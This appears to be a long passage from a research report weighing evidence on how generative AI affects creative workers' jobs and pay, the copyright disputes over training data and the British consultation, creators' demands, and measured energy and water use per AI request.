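Newswav's *Nearly three quarters of musicians fear AI will threaten their careers* reports the well-known claim that one in three creative jobs is "at risk". This is a claim about the future, which is easily confused with evidence of jobs already lost. The headline of a newspaper column by Morrison (2026), *All 2.4 million of Britain’s creative workers are at risk*, extends the risk to everyone working in Britain's creative industries.

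### Fewer uploads on Pixiv

Records of artists' activity avoid the bias that comes from who chooses to answer a survey. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) compared uploads to Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime- and manga-style pictures and comics, before and after the launch of a prominent image generator. They focused on artists who were already on the site and did not adopt AI as their main tool, because generated pictures from artists who did could have hidden a fall in handmade work.

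After the launch, illustrators uploaded less. The fall was statistically significant, meaning it is unlikely to be due to chance, but this does not indicate how large it was. Comic artists were less affected. The researchers think this is because pictures in a comic have to match one another closely, which makes generated pictures harder to use.

Uploads could have fallen after the launch for another reason, such as illustrators moving to a different site. Kim and colleagues therefore also compared illustrators with one another. Many artists on Pixiv draw characters from existing franchises such as Pokémon, and AI-generated pictures flooded some franchises more than others. A general loss of interest in Pixiv would reduce uploads across franchises, so a larger fall in the flooded ones is better evidence of the effect of AI. The researchers found that illustrators in the more flooded franchises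 cut back disproportionately.

They also found that viewers bookmarked illustrations less after the launch, which can harm artists who rely on attention to earn money. The illustrators most exposed to AI then avoided tags common on AI pictures and drew characters from a wider range of franchises, apparently to protect themselves from the competition.

The study is the best evidence here that generative AI harmed artists who did not use it, but it measures uploads and bookmarks, and an artist can post fewer pictures without losing any paid work. Some may have posted less to keep their pictures away from scrapers, as British photographers seem to have done. The average number of images on the photographers' websites fell from 14,000 to 9,000 in a year, and their association thinks fear of scraping is the most likely reason. That fear would not easily explain why viewers bookmarked illustrations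 less.

Comic artists may not stay protected as generators get better at keeping characters consistent. Corrêa de Brito (2026) reports in *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* that comic artists in the British illustrators' survey had also lost work to AI, and that some clients had hired them to redraw or refine AI pictures.

### Artists' earnings in the United States

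The main American study of artists' pay found no general collapse, according to a summary by Makridis, the economist who conducted it, in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*. He ranked artistic occupations by the share of their tasks that an LLM could plausibly do or help with. Music directors and composers scored about 0.70, special effects artists and animators 0.54, actors 0.18 and dancers 0.04. He then checked whether pay and employment changed differently in high-scoring and low-scoring occupations after generative AI spread in late 2022. He assumed that the two groups would have followed similar paths without AI.

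Wage data from employers for 2017 to 2024 show similar earnings trends in both groups, though some of the exposed occupations had modestly weaker employment growth in 2023. Census data, which also cover freelancers, show a small rise in the earnings of exposed artists in 2023 that partly faded in 2024. Their total hours rose more clearly from 2022 and stayed higher. If artists worked longer for about the same money, their hourly pay fell, which annual earnings would not show.

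These results are strong evidence against a sudden, general fall in artists' pay by 2024. They are weaker evidence about illustrators, who compete with image generators, because the ranking measures what language models can do. An occupation with a low score could still have lost work to Midjourney, which would lower earnings in the comparison group and make the exposed occupations look better by comparison.

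The data also leave out people who gave up creative work. A freelance illustrator who now works in a shop no longer counts as an artist in the Census figures, and if the lowest earners leave first, average earnings rise among those who remain. The data end in 2024, and the share of British illustrators reporting lost work rose after that.

### Job advertisements

Adobe, which sells generative AI tools, sees "redistribution rather than replacement" in the job market. Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) found that American job advertisements for creative professionals rose 8%, from about 10,500 in September 2025 to 11,300 in April 2026.

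The September advertisements came from the job sites Indeed, Behance and Dribbble. Indeed then changed its policy, so Adobe used advertisements collected by Revelio Labs, a labour-data company, for April. The change of source could easily account for the 8% increase even if employers were hiring no more people. The number of advertisements may also differ between September and April every year. Adobe discloses the change of source and acknowledges that advertisements are not the same as hires, but still lists "Creative hiring is up" as its first key finding.

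Even if the rise is real, it offers little to people who refuse to use AI. Advertisements that explicitly required AI skills rose from roughly 1,050 in September (10% of the total) to roughly 1,700 in April (15%), which accounts for about 650 of the 800 additional advertisements. The number without such a requirement rose by less than 2%. Advertisements of this kind still made up 85% of the total in April, though some of the employers may expect AI skills without listing them.

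The figures also suggest that all the growth was at larger companies, whose share of the advertisements rose from 64% to 69%, while advertisements from small businesses fell by about 7%. The change of source could have caused this shift too.

Job advertisements don't measure commissions either. When a magazine stops buying illustrations from freelancers, the number of advertisements doesn't fall, because the magazine never advertised that work. If it also advertised for a designer who can use AI, the count of creative job advertisements would rise while freelancers lost work.

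### Lower fees, shorter deadlines and changed tasks

In Adobe's interviews, creatives described losses that would not appear in its count of advertisements. Several were making fewer social media posts because clients now generated their own. A film director said teams had to produce pitches, the proposals agencies make to win work, in two or three days. Demand for high-stakes work such as commercial advertisements was steady.

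Clients may also still hire an illustrator but ask them to work from a generated image. Over a third of the British illustrators in the 2026 survey had been asked to copy, alter or redraw one. These jobs are still paid, so they would not appear in any count of lost work. But the client has already made many of the decisions that the illustrator used to make, and may expect to pay less for what looks like a correction. Illustrators who refuse AI on principle may have to turn these jobs down.

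Working faster with AI can leave creative professionals no better off. For *Generative AI in the creative sector*, Carter, Foster and colleagues interviewed ten creative practitioners in New Zealand in late 2025. Some freelancers who used to spend five days on one job were now doing a different job each day. One participant's firm had record output and revenue, but its profits had hardly changed, and the researchers note that the cost of the tools took up much of the gain. Others lost time correcting the tools' output. May (2026), in *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it*, reports on a survey of 1,033 creatives by Envato, which sells design templates and AI tools. Of these, 58% used AI every day, but only one in four reported any financial benefit.

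D&AD (2026), a British organisation that runs design and advertising awards, reports that 70% of agencies have not changed what they charge even though AI has made the work faster. It concludes that clients have received the benefit of the time saved. That follows if agencies charge by the hour, because fewer hours mean a smaller bill. If they charge a fixed price per project, they keep the saving, at least until clients ask for a discount.

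### Who loses work first

Freelancers are the easiest to drop because a client can generate a picture instead of commissioning one, whereas an employer who replaces a designer with AI has to make someone redundant. The New Zealand interviews fit this pattern. People in larger organisations said that outside photographers and videographers might be getting less of the quick, cheap work. Those who worked mainly as contractors suspected that they had lost jobs to other people's use of AI, though they were speculating.

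Illustrators who depend on occasional work also seem worse off than established ones. Median earnings were rising for full-time illustrators in the United States and Britain but shrinking for part-timers, according to The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025). This is consistent with AI taking small jobs first. It could also mean that full-time illustrators who lost work became part-time, lowering the part-time median and leaving the more successful people in the full-time group.

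Warnings that AI is eliminating junior creative jobs are common, but there is less evidence than their frequency suggests. A D&AD report says that entry-level jobs are disappearing because AI does the repetitive work beginners used to learn from. D&AD consulted 197 creative leaders and, according to May (2026) in *D&AD has a stark message for creatives*, analysed more than 10,000 award entries. Creative leaders know whether they have stopped hiring juniors, but they are a poor source on what happens to people they never hired. Shutterstock Studios, the production arm of a company that sells stock images and AI services, sponsored the report. The company's commercial interest would favour a milder conclusion about AI, so the sponsorship is not a good reason to dismiss the warning.

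Carter and colleagues' interviewees also thought beginners were the most vulnerable, but none could name a paid role that AI had eliminated in their own organisation. They said that newcomers build contacts and credentials through work that pays badly or not at all, and that AI now does much of this work. Beginners could therefore lose the usual way into the profession even if the number of paid posts stayed the same. Adobe's count does not separate junior posts from senior ones, so it can't show whether this is happening.

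Newcomers also face more competition from one another. Adobe estimates that about 12 million American adults are training to become creative professionals, roughly three times the number of current professionals and students in creative subjects combined. Three-quarters of those 12 million consider AI very important to their future careers. If even a small share succeed, they could push down fees for simple work. AI would then have hurt established illustrators by making it easier for more people to compete with them.

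CREAATIF, a British research project on how generative AI affects the creative industries, found that the effects differ by type of worker and by sector (Katell, Aitken and colleagues, 2025, *Creative Industries and GenAI*). Queen Mary University of London ran the project with the Alan Turing Institute and the Institute for the Future of Work. Workers said they felt the worth and security of their jobs were under threat, according to Queen Mary's *Creative industry workers feel job worth and security under threat from AI*. The QM Centre for Creative Collaboration's *Survey Key Findings* reports that 73% believed generative AI was changing the quality of work in the creative industries, but that figure doesn't show how many thought the change was for the worse.

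### Separating AI from other causes

The Association of Illustrators warned in its 2026 report against blaming AI for all of illustrators' difficulties, because the economy is weak and clients have long been cutting creative budgets. More than half of its respondents said their income from illustration had fallen in the past year, and 22% of those had lost more than half of it. Typical losses to AI were £2,500 to £5,000, which may explain only part of such a fall, especially for someone who used to earn a full-time living.

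Several people Carter and colleagues interviewed in New Zealand also thought that economic conditions since the COVID-19 pandemic had harmed creative workers more than AI had. Many big design clients had set up their own creative teams, which reduced their need for agencies and freelancers. Tight budgets and demands for faster delivery were common before generative AI, and layoffs in the games industry had already begun.

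Researchers can partly separate these causes by comparing people in the same market who differ in their exposure to AI. The Pixiv study does this for uploads, but trade bodies have not done so for commissions. The Association of Illustrators could ask the same members every year how many commissions they had received, and compare fields where clients often use generated images with fields where they rarely do. Children's publishing might be a useful comparison, since the *State of Illustration* survey described that market as still looking strong in 2025.

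Even that comparison could not assign every loss to a single cause, because the causes interact. A publisher whose budget has shrunk is more likely to generate a cover with AI. Without the budget cut it might have hired an illustrator, and without the AI generator it might have hired one for a lower fee or bought a stock picture.

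## How AI companies obtained and used creative work

It is much easier to find out how AI companies obtained illustrators' pictures than to prove that an illustrator lost a commission to AI. Judges, governments and some of the companies have given similar accounts of developers copying creative work on a vast scale, mostly without asking permission. The dispute is about whether they needed permission.

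### How work reached the training sets

Developers who need billions of examples often start from a collection someone else has made. The non-profit Common Crawl copies billions of web pages with crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page, and lets anyone download the copies. LAION published a list of links to pictures, and developers who use it download each picture from the site that hosts it. Several companies could therefore use a list an illustrator has never heard of to copy her portfolio without having to contact her.

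Publishers don't usually put whole books on public web pages, so developers had to buy them, license them or use pirated copies. The Pile, a collection that combines many online datasets, included a set of pirated books called Books3. Books3 has since gone offline, but American plaintiffs have cited its use in several lawsuits. Novelists have a somewhat different complaint from illustrators with public portfolios, because the novelists had never offered their books for free.

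Some websites also supply AI companies with their users' posts. People who join a social network or message board usually grant it a licence to use what they post, and that licence may be broad enough to cover AI training. Reddit, for example, has agreed to let Google and OpenAI train on its users' posts. Users legally agreed to the terms, though many did so long before they had heard of generative AI. Some platforms let users opt out, but the UK Government notes in its March 2026 report that this is not always straightforward.

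The main tool for refusing scrapers is robots.txt, a file in which the owner of a website asks crawlers to stay away. Google told the British government that such tools could give rights holders choice and control, which may be true for a newspaper with its own site. But an illustrator who posts on a social network can't edit the network's file or control whether fans repost her pictures elsewhere. Crawlers can also ignore the request. Blocking them now doesn't undo earlier copying, because a company that has already trained a model on a picture would generally have to retrain the model to be sure of removing the picture's influence.

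### What the law requires

Which copyright law applies depends on where the copying happens. In Britain, a company normally needs a licence to copy pictures to train a commercial model, because the exception for data mining (automated analysis of large amounts of material) covers only non-commercial research. In the EU, companies may mine any work they can lawfully access unless its owner has opted out in a form that software can read. When the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, the Hamburg courts found that the EU exception covered the copies LAION made while assembling its dataset.

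Large AI companies told the British government that they train their main models outside Britain, usually in the United States. A British illustrator's right to refuse therefore does little to protect her if a company copies her picture in California.

American judges decide case by case whether unlicensed copying is "fair use". They weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Under the first factor, they ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning it does something new with the work instead of replacing it. Copyright owners had reportedly brought more than 70 AI cases in American courts by March 2026.

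### The authors' case against Anthropic

The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, of the federal court in San Francisco, ruled that training an LLM on copyrighted books was fair use, and that Anthropic had acted lawfully when it bought printed books and scanned them. But Anthropic had also downloaded millions of books from pirate websites to keep in a permanent library, and he ruled that this was not fair use.

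Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion before a jury could decide what it owed for the pirated copies. Alsup gave preliminary approval in September 2025 and then retired, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Anthropic will pay about $3,000 per book for more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of them, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The settlement is the largest known in an American copyright case, as Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports. Martínez-Olguín rejected objections that the payout was too small or the lawyers' share too large, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026).

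Anthropic also had to destroy the pirated files. The settlement covers only past copying, so it does not license the books for future training. It leaves out many of the books Anthropic downloaded, because only books registered with the US Copyright Office by certain deadlines qualified. Writers who never register their work, such as most fan fiction writers, would get nothing from a settlement like this one.

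The case supports the complaint that an AI company took books without paying for them, but not the wider complaint that training requires an author's permission, since Alsup ruled that it does not. By his reasoning, Anthropic could have bought one copy of each book, scanned it and trained on it, and each author would have earned the usual royalty on one sale. The high rate of claims doesn't show that authors were satisfied, because an author who thinks the training was wrong gains nothing by leaving the money unclaimed.

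Other judges don't have to follow Alsup's ruling. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided a similar case in favour of Meta, but he wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances because a model can flood the market with competing works. This is close to creative workers' argument about jobs. The writers suing Meta lost largely because they offered too little evidence of such harm.

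In New York, Judge Sidney Stein has to decide whether he can rule without a trial on suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. In late October 2026 dozens of outside groups and individuals asked to file briefs, according to *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026), an item on PayAuthors, a website that tracks AI copyright cases. Midjourney and Runway, a company that makes video generators, supported OpenAI and Microsoft, while law professors and some AI startups supported the authors and publishers. Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* reports new suits in which two publishers and a group of authors have accused the companies behind Grok, xAI's chatbot, of pirating books to train it.

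### The visual artists' case

In January 2023 a group of artists including the cartoonist Sarah Andersen brought the first copyright class action against companies that make image generators. They sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt, a site where artists post their work, and later added Runway. Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the original complaint in October 2023 but allowed the artists to rewrite it. In August 2024 he let the copyright claims against all four companies go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' account of the facts is true, so he did not decide whether the companies had broken the law.

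The artists also have claims against Midjourney under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law. They argue that Midjourney used their names to promote its product by publishing a list of artists whose styles it could imitate. An artist could win this claim even if the court found that training on her pictures was fair use.

The case has moved slowly. In September 2026 Orrick set a hearing for 29 September 2027 on whether the artists can sue on behalf of a larger class and whether he can decide any of the issues without a trial, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). He had first planned it for November 2026, then for February 2027. He wrote that he did not expect to allow further delays, but there is still no trial date. Artists who stopped using Midjourney over its training data will have waited more than four and a half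 years for a court to consider whether the training was lawful.

Other image owners have also sued. EVOX Productions accuses Stability AI, Runway, DeviantArt and Hugging Face of misusing about 104,000 licensed car photographs. In October 2026 the first three asked the court to dismiss the claims, according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). They argued that the training was fair use, that EVOX had sued too late and that the generated pictures copied only a photographic "look". Copyright protects particular pictures, not general styles, so an illustrator may have no claim over output that imitates her style, even if she has one over the copying of her work for training.

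### Getty Images and Stability AI

Getty Images sued Stability AI in London as well as in the United States. During the London trial in 2025, Getty dropped its claim over unlicensed training because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain, so the case did not settle whether such training is lawful there.

Getty continued with a narrower argument, that Stability was dealing in an "infringing copy" by making its model available in Britain. The High Court ruled in November 2025 that a model could in principle be an infringing copy, even if the developer had trained it abroad, but only if it contained or reproduced a copy of someone's work. There was no evidence that Stable Diffusion did, so Getty lost this claim, although it won a limited trademark claim over early versions that had produced pictures with its watermark. Its appeal reached the Court of Appeal in November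 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

In a case between OpenAI and GEMA, which collects royalties for German musicians, the Munich Regional Court treated song lyrics in a model's output as evidence that the model had memorised them. Models are more likely to memorise work that appears many times in their training data, so an obscure illustrator whose pictures each appeared once would find it much harder than a famous songwriter to show that a model contains her work.

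### The companies' case

AI companies argue that a model learns from work without storing it. Google described its models to the British government as "not databases or information retrieval systems" but networks of learned relationships between pieces of text. Copyright has never protected facts, ideas or methods, and supporters of data mining say that a computer should be free to extract from a work what a person could learn by reading it. Each picture used in training has only a small influence on the model. But developers still have to copy the whole work to train on it, and the German lyrics case shows that some work remains in the model.

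Their practical argument is that if Britain requires a licence for every work, large companies can train elsewhere, while small British firms that can't afford to do so have to pay for licences or go without the works. This is a fair objection to one country acting alone, but it doesn't rebut artists who think other countries should require permission too.

Companies also point to a growing market in licences. The Independent Publishers' Guild told the government that 39% of its members had licensed content to AI companies or were in active talks. But the Creators' Rights Alliance, which represents writers, illustrators and photographers among others, said that few deals had benefited individual creators and that any payments would be very small.

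### The British consultation

The British government's consultation, which closed on 25 February 2025, offered four options, including the opt-out plan that the government preferred at the time. The results are in its *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025).

| Option | Share of online responses |
|---|---|
| Require licences in all cases | 88% |
| Leave the law as it is | 7% |
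| Allow data mining unless the owner opts out | 3% |
| Allow data mining with no opt-out | 0.5% |
| No preference given | 1.5% |

Most of the responses came from rights holders and the creative industries, including many individual creators and performers. The technology sector sent fewer, and most of its respondents preferred one of the two data mining options. Over 3,000 of the roughly 11,500 responses used or adapted template replies. About 80 officials read the responses without using AI, so the count avoids the weakness of GDC's machine-sorted answers, but the respondents were self-selected and so aren't a representative sample.

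The 88% figure covers only the 10,112 people and organisations that used the online form. The later report also included preferences from emailed replies, which raised support for leaving the law unchanged to 10% and left support for the opt-out plan at 3%. On that count, at most about 87% supported licensing in all cases. Woodbridge and O'Hare are wrong to describe "the 88% of UK creators demanding licensing in all cases", because not all respondents were creators and most British creators did not respond.

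Many supporters of stronger copyright were content with the existing rules on permission, but wanted the government to enforce them and make companies disclose their training data. The 88% who chose stronger copyright and the 7% who chose no change were therefore closer in their views than they appear. Together they made up the 95% of online respondents who rejected both data mining exceptions.

Creators objected to the opt-out partly because it would be hard to use. A template reply argued that small creators were the least likely to reserve their rights. UK Music, which represents the music industry, objected on principle that "consent must be obtained, never assumed". Several developers of large models opposed the plan for the opposite reason. They thought opting out could be made easy, but expected that many owners would then refuse and the exception would have little effect.

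According to HSF Kramer's *UK Government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed*, a House of Lords committee called in March 2026 for a system based on licensing and for compulsory disclosure of training data, shortly before the government dropped its preference for the opt-out.

### What creators ask for

Creators often summarise their demands as consent, credit and compensation. For *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, researchers interviewed seven artists and designers, six writers and seven programmers for about an hour each to find out what these words meant to them. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and the freelance site Fiverr, and the participants' average age was 29, so the study shows the range of demands better than it shows how common each one is.

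Almost all the participants wanted companies to ask before training on their work. Some employees thought this unnecessary because their employer owned what they made at work. Others thought asking would be meaningless. One programmer said, "we can't really tell them they can't use our code for training". People who could lose their jobs by refusing can't consent freely, so the researchers suggest that works councils or similar bodies might negotiate for employees collectively.

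Several also wanted to be able to reconsider. One programmer was comfortable with training while the tools were weak but would be much more reluctant if they became good enough to threaten his job. The researchers therefore recommend that companies ask again as the technology advances. A creator who agreed in 2024 could then withhold new work in 2026, but the earlier agreement would stand. Removing work from a finished model would be difficult, and the researchers do not think a later refusal should oblige a company to do so.

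All 20 wanted payment, though many employees regarded their salary as enough for work they did for their employer, unless the company kept using it after they left. They felt differently about personal projects. One designer did not care about his work for users and the business, but would never want anyone to profit from "the stuff that I really care about", so an automatic payment would not replace permission for that work.

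Participants disagreed most about the demand for credit. Some wanted recognition, but others thought they were too little known for it to matter, or feared that people would associate them with whatever the model produced. One designer worried that a far-right group might generate images with a model trained on his work. Automatically naming every contributor would harm people like him, so creators would need to be able to claim or decline credit.

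Participants also wanted transparency, because without it they can't exercise their other rights. A writer who doesn't know that a publisher is selling her stories as training data can't refuse or ask for a fee. Some also wanted clear labels on AI-generated work, partly for practical reasons. An illustrator who pays for an image library complained about having to search through AI pictures that people were passing off as human work.

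### Adobe's terms of use

Distrust also spread from companies that scraped the web to Adobe, whose programs many designers have used for their whole careers. In early June 2024, customers had to accept revised terms of use to keep using programs such as Photoshop. The terms allowed Adobe to access customers' content "through both automated and manual methods" and to analyse it with techniques such as machine learning. They also granted Adobe a licence to reproduce, modify and make new works from that content in order to operate or improve its software.

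Users feared that Adobe would train Firefly on their private files, and some also worried that Adobe employees could look at confidential client work. Much of the language in Adobe's terms was ordinary for online software, since a service has to copy and alter a customer's picture just to display a small preview of it. But "improving" software could include training an AI model, and designers had no way to check how Adobe interpreted the word.

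Adobe replied within days that it had never trained Firefly on customers' content and did not claim to own their work. On 18 June it published new terms that promised not to train generative AI on customers' content, except for pictures people submit for sale on Adobe Stock, its stock image marketplace. It also said it did not scan files stored only on a customer's own computer, but did check files in its online storage for illegal material such as child abuse images.

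Nobody showed that Adobe had trained on private files, so the dispute is evidence of customers' distrust rather than of misconduct. More than a year after the promise, one of the illustrators surveyed by Jiang and colleagues had stopped using Adobe's programs because of the same fear.

### Whether licensed models change refusers' minds

The licensed pictures used to train Firefly came mainly from Adobe Stock. Many contributors had uploaded their work before Firefly existed, under general terms that let Adobe use it to develop its products. Adobe later paid these contributors a bonus. Bloomberg reported in April 2024 that about 5% of Firefly's training images were AI-generated, some with Midjourney. An artist who avoids Midjourney because of concerns about consent could reasonably ask whether Firefly has the same problem.

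The word "licensed" can also describe only part of a model's training. Many developers fine-tune another company's general model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised collection. They may have paid for every item in that collection even though the original model learned from scraped pages. Artists who care about consent would need to know about both stages.

Some artists and designers interviewed for *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* preferred tools trained on licensed or public-domain images, such as Firefly, to avoid legal and ethical problems. Training data can therefore affect which tool people choose when they are already willing to use one, but the interviews provide little evidence about people who refuse to use any. The best evidence about them is still the contrast between the game interns who welcomed Firefly and the visual artists surveyed by Jiang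 and colleagues, who had mostly ignored it.

Neither study was designed to test the effect of licensing. A better test would be to offer people who refuse to use AI differently trained versions of the same image generator, tell them accurately how their version was trained, and record who is still using it several weeks later. Asking them whether they would use a licensed model would be cheaper but less reliable, because people who object to unlicensed training may say yes to support the principle and then still not want the tool.

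## Measurements of energy and water use

People outside the creative professions also avoid AI because of its effect on the environment. In a poll published in May 2026, SurveyMonkey (2026) and the broadcaster CNBC asked American workers and students whether they had ever avoided AI and why.

| Reason for avoiding AI | Workers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 37% | 37% |
| Moral or ethical concerns | 28% | 36% |
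| Not accurate or useful | 26% | 37% |
| Environmental concerns | 19% | 36% |

*CNBC Survey Shows 65% Of Workers Have Avoided Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll of 3,597 people in which nearly two-thirds of the workers had avoided AI for at least one reason. The environment was the least common reason among workers but about as common as the others among students. The poll counted people who had skipped AI once the same as people who never use it, so these figures are much higher than the share who refuse to use it at all.

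In a follow-up poll in August, SurveyMonkey (2026) asked people why they hesitated to use AI. Among workers who used it at least weekly, 18% cited environmental concerns, compared with 27% of those who used it once a month or less and between 21% and 26% of those who never used it. CIO Dive reports that the sample was 1,686 workers and students.

In *Relief or displacement?* (2025), Dangol, Bowers and colleagues interviewed 22 teachers in a large American school district that had encouraged them to try AI. A few were reluctant to use it for environmental reasons. One primary school teacher used AI less after seeing "some stuff about how much water is used". A science teacher, who called themselves perhaps the most vocal opponent of AI in their school, had told colleagues about the water used to cool servers. Both still used AI every week.

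These teachers were responding to what they had read or heard. Published estimates for a single chatbot answer differ by a factor of about 100, mostly because researchers count different things and measure different kinds of requests.

### Training models and answering requests

AI companies use electricity to develop models and to answer requests with them. A watt-hour (Wh) is the electricity a one-watt device uses in an hour.

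Developing AI models takes a great deal of electricity before anyone sends a prompt. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the final training run of xAI's Grok 4 used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. At the three developers for which Epoch AI has estimates, final runs took less than a quarter of the computing used for research and development, so an estimate that covers only the final run leaves out most of that computing. The rest went to experiments, failed attempts and models that the companies never released.

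The electricity used to develop a model does not depend on how many people use it, but the electricity used to answer requests grows with each one. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026), a review of research on computing, finds that answering requests now uses more electricity than training because so many people use AI.

Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot takes about 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy used in development. That is less than a microwave uses in ten seconds.

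### Text prompts

Google has published the most detailed company measurement. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt to Gemini Apps, Google's AI assistant, used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. The researchers, who all work at Google, metered the power supplies of the machines that run the assistant. They added the energy used by machines on standby for sudden demand and by cooling and power conversion, then divided the total by the number of prompts. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh of the 0.24, and the ordinary processors and memory beside them used 0.06 Wh. When the researchers counted only the chips at Google's most efficient sites, as a laboratory benchmark might, they got 0.10 Wh.

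Google's researchers calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models from lowest to highest, and reported the average for the model that answered the middle prompt, 0.24 Wh, as the median. This figure is a reasonable guide to the energy used by an ordinary request. Multiplying it by the number of prompts will probably underestimate the company's total, because a small number of long or awkward prompts use a disproportionate amount of electricity. The paper doesn't give the overall average needed to calculate that total.

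In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025), Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues calculated a median of 0.31 Wh per query from the speed and power use of typical hardware. At that rate, a billion queries would use 0.31 GWh, but they estimate that serving a billion queries a day uses 0.7 GWh.

In the newest comparison, *TokWatt*, from October 2026, Bahi (2026) collected 134 published estimates and adjusted them to cover the same equipment, which gave 0.34 Wh for a short chat answer. Five estimates for ordinary commercial chatbots, made in different ways, fall between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. One of them comes from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who gave 0.34 Wh without explaining how the company calculated it. Google's figure could still be somewhat low, but the agreement among these estimates makes it unlikely to be wrong by a factor of ten.

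Older figures were about ten times higher. In 2023 Alex de Vries estimated that a ChatGPT request used about 3 Wh, based on assumptions about the hardware and the length of a typical exchange. Researchers who ran the open model BLOOM in 2022 measured about 4 Wh per request, but they processed requests one at a time. Commercial services process many together, which wastes less of each chip's capacity.

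Google says the energy for its median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, which implies about 8 Wh at the start. The objection to energy use per prompt was therefore much stronger in early 2024 than a year later. Most of the fall came from changes to the models. Because the median depends on which model answers the middle prompt, Google could lower it sharply by sending ordinary requests to a smaller model, without making its largest models more efficient.

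### Water

Elsworth and colleagues at Google estimate that the company's median prompt uses 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops. They multiplied the electricity used per prompt by the average amount of water that Google's data centres evaporate for cooling, 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour. They did not count the water that power stations use to generate the electricity.

*Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (2023) is the source of the well-known claim about a bottle of water. It estimates that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, used half a litre of water for every 10 to 50 medium-length answers, or 10 to 50 millilitres each. It assumes that servers used 4 Wh per request, about 17 times Google's later measurement, and includes the water used to generate electricity. The estimate was reasonable for an older model and a wider definition of water use, but people often repeat it as a fact about current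 chatbots.

Water estimates still differ more than electricity estimates. In 2025 the French company Mistral reported 45 millilitres for an answer of about 300 words, more than 170 times Google's figure. Mistral's number comes from a life-cycle assessment, a method that can include stages such as making the hardware.

Even the high estimates are small compared with household water use. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, quotes a calculation by Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data that 100 prompts a day at 2 millilitres each would equal 0.01% of the average American's daily water use. With Mistral's higher figure per prompt, the share would be about 0.3%.

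Google used 10.9 billion gallons (about 41 billion litres) of water across all its services in 2025. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, compares this with the water use of 40 of the 120 golf courses in California's Coachella Valley. The same amount of water matters more in a dry valley than beside a large river. Google says it will use air to cool new data centres in places short of water, but air cooling uses more electricity than water cooling.

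### Images, video and coding agents

Far fewer measurements exist for anything other than text. Bahi's figure for generating one image is 1.2 Wh, a little under four times the figure for a chat answer. It is based on three estimates, with a range of 0.63 to 13 Wh.

Three estimates of the energy used to generate a short video clip range from 4.3 Wh, for a model running on a single chip, to 944 Wh. The middle estimate is 124 Wh, about 360 times the energy of a chat answer, but the range is too wide for that figure to mean much. All the models were open and produced fairly low-resolution clips. Companies have not published measurements for the leading commercial video generators.

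Large claims about the energy use of AI video often depend on the highest of these estimates. The website glia.ca warns that an hour of AI video takes about 680 kilowatt-hours, which equals 944 Wh for every five seconds. With Bahi's middle figure, an hour of five-second clips would take about 90 kilowatt-hours.

"Reasoning" models, which write out long working before answering, use about 4.7 Wh per answer. Coding agents use much more because one instruction can set off many calls to the model and the agent rereads its earlier work at each step. For *The real energy use of agentic AI*, published in The Climate Brink, the climate researcher Zeke Hausfather analysed his own logs from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2026, his 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 calls to the model. About 96% of the tokens processed were earlier material being reread,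 and 0.4% were new text the model wrote.

Hausfather estimates that his own use of AI agents takes about 150 Wh per prompt and 3 kWh a day, more than two refrigerators use. His token counts are exact, but he had to guess the energy per token because Anthropic doesn't publish it, and he gives a plausible range of 60 to 290 Wh per prompt. He also uses agents unusually heavily. Couch used a similar method and estimated 41 Wh for one of his typical sessions, which might contain several prompts.

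### One day's use

If a writer sends 50 text prompts in a working day at 0.24 Wh each, the prompts use 12 Wh. A 30-watt laptop running for eight hours uses 240 Wh, so the prompts add 5%, as much as leaving the laptop on for another 24 minutes. The table gives similar calculations for other uses, and all its figures except the 12 Wh are Bahi's.

| Use in one day | Electricity | Range | Compared with the laptop |
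|---|---|---|---|
| 50 text prompts | 12 Wh | 8–50 Wh | 5% |
| 50 images | 60 Wh | 32–650 Wh | 25% |
| 50 reasoning answers | 235 Wh | 55–1,700 Wh | About the same |
| 10 short videos | 1,240 Wh | 43–9,440 Wh | 5 times |
| 10 coding-agent tasks | 1,500 Wh | 600–2,900 Wh | 6 times |

An average American household uses about 29,000 Wh a day, so the text prompts would add 0.04% to its electricity use and the agent tasks about 5%. A programmer who runs agents all day may use a hundred times as much electricity on AI as an illustrator who generates a few images.

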